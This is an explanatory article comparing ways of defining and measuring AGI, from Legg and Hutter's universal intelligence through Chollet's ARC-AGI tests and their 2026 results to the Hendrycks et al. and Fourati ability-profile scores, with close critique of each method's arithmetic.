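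The usual reply is that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Legg and Hutter proposed limiting the machine's own complexity and hoped that, for very capable agents, switching between simple machines would make little difference. Legg and Veness are somewhat encouraged that BF, the first and only machine they tried, gave sensible results. Their evidence suggests that results need not be arbitrary in practice. However, small changes to one language are a mild test, and there is still no agreed way to decide which machine is the natural one.

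In practice, the choice of machine also affects which agents score well. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that handle lists well, while one resembling Prolog would favour those that handle logical rules. They think that if testers use a complicated machine at all, it should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is as likely in the test as it is in life. Building such a machine would be very difficult, and testers would also have to decide whose life to copy, since a surgeon and a farmer face different challenges.

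### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that this dependence is general. Calling a system AGI, he says, has no definite meaning until someone states the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use. He lists nine conditions for AGI, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness, and offers proofs that generality is fragile and that no program can certify it.

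The central theorem is correct but elementary. A system that does well on one task and badly on another has a high average if the first task gets all the weight and a low average if the second does. Several of the stronger conclusions do not follow from their proofs.

Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change in how often tasks come up can make a system lose its AGI status. But his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose the definition requires success on 95 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 1 per cent. The system would fall below the standard only if the tasks it fails became more than four percentage points more common. Only a system already on the borderline could lose its status through a tiny change.

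The argument about robustness has a similar fault. The definition permits a certain share of failures when tasks change slightly, but the proof treats any failure as a breach. It relies on 1 being no greater than 1 minus the permitted share, which is false unless that share is zero. On transfer, Majumdar uses a formula that limits the gap between a system's average score on its training tasks and its expected score on new ones. The limit is small when the system has absorbed little information from the training tasks. He concludes that the observed score is then unreliable, the reverse of what the formula implies.

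Majumdar's claims about testing also fail. One proof is meant to show that observing a system on a sample of tasks cannot settle whether it is AGI for every possible mix of tasks, but the final inequality does not follow from the line before it. A tester who draws tasks at random can estimate a failure rate as closely as needed by drawing more of them, though borderline cases will always require very large samples. Majumdar bases his claim that no program can certify AGI on Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide non-trivial questions about what an arbitrary program does. The theorem covers programs that may run for ever, but his agents have a fixed budget, so an examiner could run the agent on every task in a finite list. Certification might still be impossible for an infinite list, but that would need a different proof.

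A definition can also avoid weights by requiring a minimum score on every task, like the last row of the table in the first section. Majumdar's own mathematics allows this, since he proves that a system's lowest average over all possible weightings equals its score on its worst task. He rejects these definitions because a single very hard task could decide the result. That is a good practical objection, but it does not make such definitions meaningless.

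Majumdar is still right that nobody can assess generality without saying which tasks count and, if the scores are averaged, how much weight each task gets. Legg and Hutter's formula meets this requirement once someone chooses a reference machine, because the machine fixes the weight of every environment. Majumdar's claim that predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error is too broad. It applies only to predictions that don't specify the tasks, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage does specify them.

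## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills: the ARC tests

Legg and Hutter's measure counts reward regardless of how the agent came to earn it, so even a gigantic table of ready-made answers can be intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued instead that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence unless the examiner also knows how much knowledge and practice the system needed to acquire it.

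### How developers can buy skill

A developer can raise a system's skill in ways that require little intelligence from the system. The developer can build in knowledge of the task, as the programmers of early chess machines did, or give the system so much practice that it has already seen something similar to every test situation. Chollet argued that enough of either can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task, and that the system may still perform very poorly when the task changes.

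Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. In slightly simplified notation:

I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that the examiner requires on a task, and w is the weight the examiner gives that task. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system up to the required level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula. The fraction at the end contains the main idea:

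- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training does not supply.
- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system had built in from the start.
- E, for experience, is the new and relevant information that the system received in training, on the same scale.

Chollet expresses all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task, so he uses the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter.

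Suppose this shortest program is 100 bits long and training leaves half of it to be worked out, so GD is 0.5. Two learners start with built-in knowledge worth 50 bits. The first needs another 50 bits of relevant information and scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The second fails to absorb much of what it sees and needs 150 bits to reach the same standard, so it scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25. They end up equally skilled, but the first learner was twice as efficient. A table of answers to every possible question would score close to zero, because it would leave nothing to generalise.

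Nobody can calculate this score for a real system. The length of the shortest program is uncomputable, as discussed in the previous section. And when a language model has been trained on much of the internet, nobody knows how much of the solution to a given puzzle it has already absorbed. Chollet's own test avoids the calculation by counting successes on puzzles designed to keep P and E small and roughly equal for every test-taker.

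### Puzzles on coloured grids

That test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to six according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, cell by cell. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and the second shows the same lines with every black cell they enclose turned yellow.

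The puzzles are meant to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, ideas that people acquire very early in life, such as that objects persist and that a closed line has an inside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules or gives symbols meanings. For example, a puzzle might include a key in which a shape with one hole is red and a shape with two holes is blue, and the solver must count the holes in each grey shape to recolour it. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests and their competitions. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people spend about 30 seconds on average on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. More than 400 untrained people helped check that the harder puzzles were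 solvable.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved roughly 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a model continues training on the few examples given in each puzzle. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared at the end of that year and soon did far better. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. When the test launched, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored zero, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. The winning competition entry of 2025 reached 24 per cent, and ARC Prize (2025) put its cost at $0.20 per puzzle. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol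 had scored above 90 per cent on both versions, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

Part of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from greater efficiency in learning new skills. A company can have a model repeatedly invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning, until the training covers most kinds of puzzle that the private set could contain. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or its colours, yet wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC. This shows that the model was trained on ARC material, but not how much that training raised its score.

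Results from small specialised systems suggest that practice on ARC-style puzzles can raise scores considerably. Cognizant, a technology company, trained a model with 75 million parameters only on ARC data and reports a score of about 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The company ran the test itself, using the public puzzles and allowing two attempts at each. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes a network with only 7 million parameters that reached 45 per cent. Neither model could hold a conversation or write a program. On Chollet's view, both are clever engineering, and their scores reflect their designers' understanding of the puzzles much more than general intelligence.

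### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

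One game, cd82, contains a bucket of paint and a small target picture. One key turns the bucket and another pours. To reproduce the picture and win, the player has to realise that the bucket must be lined up before it is dipped. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified what the turning key did by the fourth move and what the pouring key did by the sixth, but never combined the two actions. In another game, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook what it was playing for something like Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves as a result.

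The designers tried to prevent success through luck or memory. They ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it never complete a level beyond the first. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which contain 183 levels by the count in *Schema* (2026). Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The competition uses the last 55, which are fully private. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should be of limited use. The foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that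 scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. (ARC Prize's later data release, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 458 participants.) The participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them finished every level.

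For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two, as the human baseline. The level score is the baseline divided by the system's number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 20 actions and the system needs 25, it scores (20/25)² = 64 per cent. If it needs 40, it scores 25 per cent. Level scores then go into a weighted average for the game, in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. An invented game with five levels might go like this:

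| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted total is 6.31 out of 15, so the system scores 42 per cent for the game. Without the squaring it would have scored 51 per cent. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the scores for all games.

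A system that beats the human baseline on a level can score above 100 per cent there, which helps to make up for a poor level elsewhere in the same game. The technical paper's text limits a level's score to 115 per cent, but its printed formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132 per cent. The difference rarely matters, because a game's score is separately capped at the weighted share of levels completed. In the example above, that cap is 10/15, or 67 per cent.

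To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level that took so long would earn at most 4 per cent anyway. That is true of the level itself, but levels come in a fixed order, so a system stopped on an early level also loses its chance at the later ones, which carry the most weight.

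The rule changed soon after launch. The first version used the second-best of ten players as the baseline and gave no extra credit for beating it, according to The Decoder's March article *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The rule described above comes from the paper's April revision.

When the foundation says that humans solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two people in ten finished each game. The figure does not measure how well a typical person did. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. momom2, writing on an internet forum, calls the contrast between 100 per cent for people and under 1 per cent for machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce the gap. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, because the two percentages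 measure different things. But it does not explain away the low machine scores, since a system that fails to see what a paint bucket is for would do badly under any sensible scoring rule.

A deeper limitation is that the score covers only part of Chollet's formula. Actions are a reasonable stand-in for E, the experience that a player needs within the game. But the score does not count thinking, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a system may reason for an hour between two moves without lowering its score. The score also leaves out P, the player's prior knowledge. The test assumes that the games are novel enough to keep prior knowledge equal, which depends on what AI companies have trained their models on.

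### The results

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and six months later the best score was almost 100%. The table gives the main results for all three versions. The July 2026 results come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Costs are for the whole run unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

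| Date | Test and task set | System | Score | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Competition winner | about 20% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Competition entry | 53.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | $0.004 per puzzle | eWeek |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Competition winner (NVARC) | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle | ARC Prize |
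| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% on each | – | Alberto |
| August 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 preview, three hidden games | StochasticGoose | 12.58% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | about $10,000 | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | OpenAI |
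| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, public; OpenAI's own run | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | – | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, provider's settings | 99.9% | $18,817 | ARC Prize |

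The preview winner of August 2025 was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried as many of those as it could. It scored 12.58 per cent on three early games, so this result is not comparable with the scores below it.

The foundation's own competition, ARC Prize 2026, is separate from these commercial results. Entries run without internet access, which rules out GPT, Claude and every other model that runs on a company's own servers, and winners must publish their code. ARC Prize scheduled the announcement of results for 4 December 2026. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 with an entry that ARC Prize describes as a small open model that plays each game by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs found that the model did worse with hand-made tools than when left to improvise. On the ARC-AGI-2 track, Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression,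 Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report a score of 31.53 per cent for their own entry, which combines the 2025 winner with a program that has no neural network.

### One model, two scores

The last two rows of the table are the same model playing the same games. The 37 points between them come from the harness.

A language model retains nothing between requests, so at each move the harness has to send it the game so far. A reasoning model writes a long private chain of thought before each reply. When OpenAI's staff looked into Sol's poor result in July, they found that the official harness discarded this private reasoning after every move. The model still received its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

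The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A full picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. People take about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so the harness could drop the start of that level before a model reached the end.

OpenAI changed both things. It kept the private reasoning from one request to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of the conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own product on the easier set of games, and it published no score for either change alone. Sol's two scores are still comparable because both runs used the same games. The Decoder's headline compares the 38.3 per cent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2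 per cent, but those scores come from different sets of games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and only 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize's own tests of Astra then showed the effect on the semi-private games. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, using both the standard harness and what it calls the Provider Adapter, which keeps the reasoning and compacts long conversations. The table gives each score and the cost of the run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

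| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Without it, more reasoning mostly raises the score and lowers the cost, presumably because a model that understands the game finishes sooner. The bottom row doesn't easily fit the usual explanation. If the setting does what its name suggests, a model with no reasoning effort has little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raises its score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. Compaction may therefore account for more of the gain than preserved reasoning, at least for Astra. ARC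 Prize has not published runs that separate the two.

### Which score measures the model

ARC Prize keeps both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to work under those conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

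The case for the standard harness is strongest for comparisons between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8, used scores from different harnesses. The proper comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, still a very large gain in about two months. A harness may also contain its designers' intelligence. In the foundation's early trials, Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that Duke University researchers had built while studying three public games. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. Such uneven results look more like the effect of good hints than of general ability.

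The technical paper also concluded from that trial that the format in which models received the games did not limit their performance. OpenAI's findings make this doubtful. The Duke harness let the model search its past moves by running code, so along with any hints it supplied memory, which the official format lacked.

OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning and that its customers use them that way, so a test that removes this access measures an artificial handicap. A comparison with people supports this. The participants in San Francisco had no notepad or computer tools, but they could remember why they had made each move. The adapter therefore seems the fairer condition for comparing a machine's learning with a person's. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system also supports using it.

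Chollet largely accepted this in July, before Astra appeared. In a response added to The Decoder's article, he said that harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits, but that general settings any customer can use are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". The standard harness may have had a parity problem too, because the same interface can suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

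ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs in a sandbox while it played. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness from the chip maker Nvidia, but does not say which set of games it played, so that result cannot be compared with the official ones.

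### What a score near 100 per cent shows

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that even a machine that solved the games would need far more trial and error than a person. In its notes, Astra reduced each game to its own shorthand of objects, positions and rules, and used it to plan several moves ahead, which may explain this efficiency.

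This is good evidence that a machine can learn some unfamiliar things from little experience, the ability Chollet said earlier systems lacked. The evidence would be stronger if anyone outside OpenAI knew what Astra had trained on. The foundation says it discounts systems prepared for its games "to the extent possible", but a company could generate thousands of similar games, as the foundation suspects companies did with the puzzles. There is no published evidence that OpenAI did so. Astra was efficient only in its use of experience, not money. The 99.9 per cent run cost an average of about $342 for each of the 55 games, compared with roughly $13 for a human attempt before bonuses.

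ARC Prize had earlier tied its tests closely to AGI. Before the games came out, it wrote of the gap between people and machines: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." When it released them, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported its claim that the new test would warn of AGI's arrival. A gap can show that AGI has not arrived, but closing it would not necessarily prove that AGI has. ARC Prize now takes this position, and says it warned at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

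ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but ARC-AGI-3 tests only a narrow range of those skills. Each game has fixed rules, a definite way to win and a small set of controls, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most people solve or abandon a game within ten minutes. Learning a trade takes months, the goals are often vague, other people react to what the learner does, and mistakes cannot always be undone. A system could be excellent at the games and poor at learning a trade, so ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and makes no stronger claim.

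The foundation has not announced a successor. It says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems. Case and Danger already refer to an "ARC-AGI-4" on open-ended innovation. Such a test would be harder to score than the games, because there is no human move count to compare with for an invention nobody has made yet.

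## Scoring machines against a profile of human cognitive abilities

The ARC-AGI-3 games test how quickly a player works out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A typical intelligence test for people covers much more, including vocabulary, arithmetic, memory, pattern puzzles and speed, and gives a score for each part as well as a total. In 2025 and 2026, two groups of researchers proposed ways to do the same for machines.

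Most major intelligence tests now draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It is based on over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. The top layer is a general factor, which captures the tendency of all the scores to rise and fall together.

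### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned this theory into a scoring system for machines. It defines AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. The paper has more than 30 authors, including Kevin McGrew, who has written much of the recent work on the theory, and Gary Marcus, who made the bet with Brundage. It calls the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, but refers readers to work on the theory's limitations.

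Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI using ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI. The definition leaves out physical skills, and they say that the total does not directly predict how much work a system could automate. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
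| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
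| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, including 13 in mathematics and reasoning and 10 in vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only these two models. The scores therefore cover AI only up to 2025 and may be a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

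### Scoring on-the-spot reasoning

On-the-spot reasoning has five parts, and for each part Hendrycks and colleagues name a test and a pass mark.

| Part | Points available | Test and pass mark | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Raven's matrices, in pictures and in words | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 2 |
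| Planning | 1 | 90% on Natural Plan and on the BlocksWorld tasks of PlanBench | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 |

Theory of mind means working out what other people know or believe. In one example, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system is asked whether Mary is likely to know this.

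Raven's matrices are grids of patterns with one pattern missing, and the test-taker has to find the rule and fill the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles, each with a version in pictures and a version in words. For each version, a system gets no points below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. GPT-5's two points could be two for one version and none for the other, or one for each. The scale is also coarse, since a system at the 51st percentile gets the same score as one at the 89th.

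In the card-sorting test, the test-taker sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, and learns only whether each choice was right. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3 as a related challenge. GPT-6 Astra's results on its games suggest that a newer model might well earn the point that GPT-5 missed, although the two tests are different.

### What a person would score

Most well-educated adults would score below 100 per cent, so GPT-5's score of 57 per cent does not mean that it was 57 per cent as capable as an ordinary graduate. Full marks in algebra require solving competition-level problems, and full marks in calculus require knowing functions of several variables. A system can also earn three points by producing images and short videos, though Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people often need tools to produce complicated images.

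The memory tests are demanding too. In one, the system sees 10 to 20 words and must recall at least 90 per cent of them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with at least 90 per cent of its answers correct. Few people could do that after seeing the words once.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, rather than anyone with a degree. This makes the definition consistent but sets a much higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. If a sample of graduates took all the tests and averaged, for example, 80 per cent, GPT-5's score would look closer to human performance.

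### Jagged profiles and missing memory

GPT-5's scores form a jagged profile, with full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. Demis Hassabis used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in February 2026, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). A Google DeepMind model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but such models still made mistakes in elementary mathematics. Hassabis said developers would have to fix this inconsistency before reaching AGI. He also wanted systems to keep learning from experience, unlike current models, which he described as "kind of frozen and put out into the world".

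The storage tests measure this kind of learning. A tester teaches the system something, gives it two days' or a week's worth of other experiences, then asks about the material in a new session. The material might be a 3,000-word story, a named cipher, or how a user wants to sign formal emails. The new session matters because a model can easily repeat what is still in its context window, the text it can take in at one time.

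Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, developers give a model a huge context window because it cannot store what it learns, or let it search the internet because it invents facts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and do not work for tasks that build up weeks of information. That is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't settle what should count as memory, since many people also manage long projects by keeping notes.

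The storage tests ban external tools such as internet search, but it is less clear whether they also ban notes that a product saves and reloads by itself. Burnell and colleagues would judge such a product by how well it keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. The same product could therefore get no credit for memory on the storage tests and a good score from Burnell and colleagues.

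### How the averaging rule decides the result

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the total score could be misleading and recommend publishing the full profile with it. In their example, a system that could store nothing new would still score 90 per cent if it were perfect in the other nine abilities.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the problem lies in the arithmetic mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. This effect is limited because no ability can earn more than 10 points, so superhuman mathematics counts for no more than very good human mathematics. But a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would still score 90 out of 100.

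The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero, whatever the other nine scores are. As percentages of the points available, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, but their geometric mean is 0.

Instead of choosing one of these rules, Fourati uses a family of averages that includes both:

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

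Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. For example, scores of 80 and 20 have an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 40 and a harmonic mean of 32, while two scores of 50 give 50 for any value of p.

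Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1, which corresponds to the area under the curve on a graph. On this measure, he reports 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. His scores for GPT-5 average 58 per cent, one point more than the current figure.

The formula is undefined when a score is zero and p is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 instead of 0. His formula uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which that floor would give about 10. He would get 16 only if the scores ran from 0 to 1, which would make the floor 0.0001 per cent. The table applies three floors to GPT-5's current scores.

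| Value used for the zero | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit of ever smaller floors) | 0% | about 22% |
| 0.0001% | 15% | about 23% |
| 1% | 39% | about 36% |

Changing the floor hardly affects Fourati's measure as long as the floor stays tiny, which is an advantage over the geometric mean. But he describes the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect, and few tests can distinguish 1 per cent from zero, so a floor of 1 per cent can be justified. With that floor, GPT-5's score rises by more than half.

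How the abilities are divided matters even more. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities, while Burnell and colleagues have a single faculty of memory. If GPT-5's storage and retrieval scores are combined into one, it gets 20 per cent for memory, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine scores is 54 per cent, even though the model and its test results are unchanged.

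Averages also hide zeros within the abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on at least one part of seven of the ten abilities. Fourati calculates that its score for on-the-spot reasoning would fall from 70 to 19 per cent under a weighted geometric mean, because it did not earn the point for adaptation. Under a strict rule that a zero on any part makes the whole ability zero, GPT-5 would score zero on most abilities, which would poorly describe a model that could transcribe speech and solve logic problems.

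Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the 24 per cent his measure gives GPT-5 than to the arithmetic mean. His measure gives GPT-4 7 per cent, and the model scored 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and two near matches could easily be chance. By July 2026, another OpenAI model had scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but a high score on that benchmark does not show that a model's abilities are balanced.

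Fourati's stronger argument is that abilities depend on one another. A person who cannot hold facts in mind reasons badly, and a machine that cannot learn from experience has to start each job from scratch. A strict average, such as the geometric mean, rises more when developers fix such a weakness. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose storage score rises from 0 to 30 per cent, with its other scores unchanged. The arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, and the geometric mean from 0 to 54.

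Whether that is the right amount of credit depends on what the system is for. A system that scores 100 per cent in nine abilities and zero in memory storage gets about 36 per cent on Fourati's measure if the zero is left unadjusted. A system that scores 40 per cent in all ten abilities gets 40 per cent and ranks higher. That order might be right for a job that lasts months, but most users would prefer the first system for answering separate legal or medical questions.

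### Percentiles instead of a total

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 has no total, only a percentile for each of its ten faculties. Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

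The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The group does not claim that the list is final and thinks some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for machines.

Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and an independent auditor. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty and include some that people find easy and machines find hard. A sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

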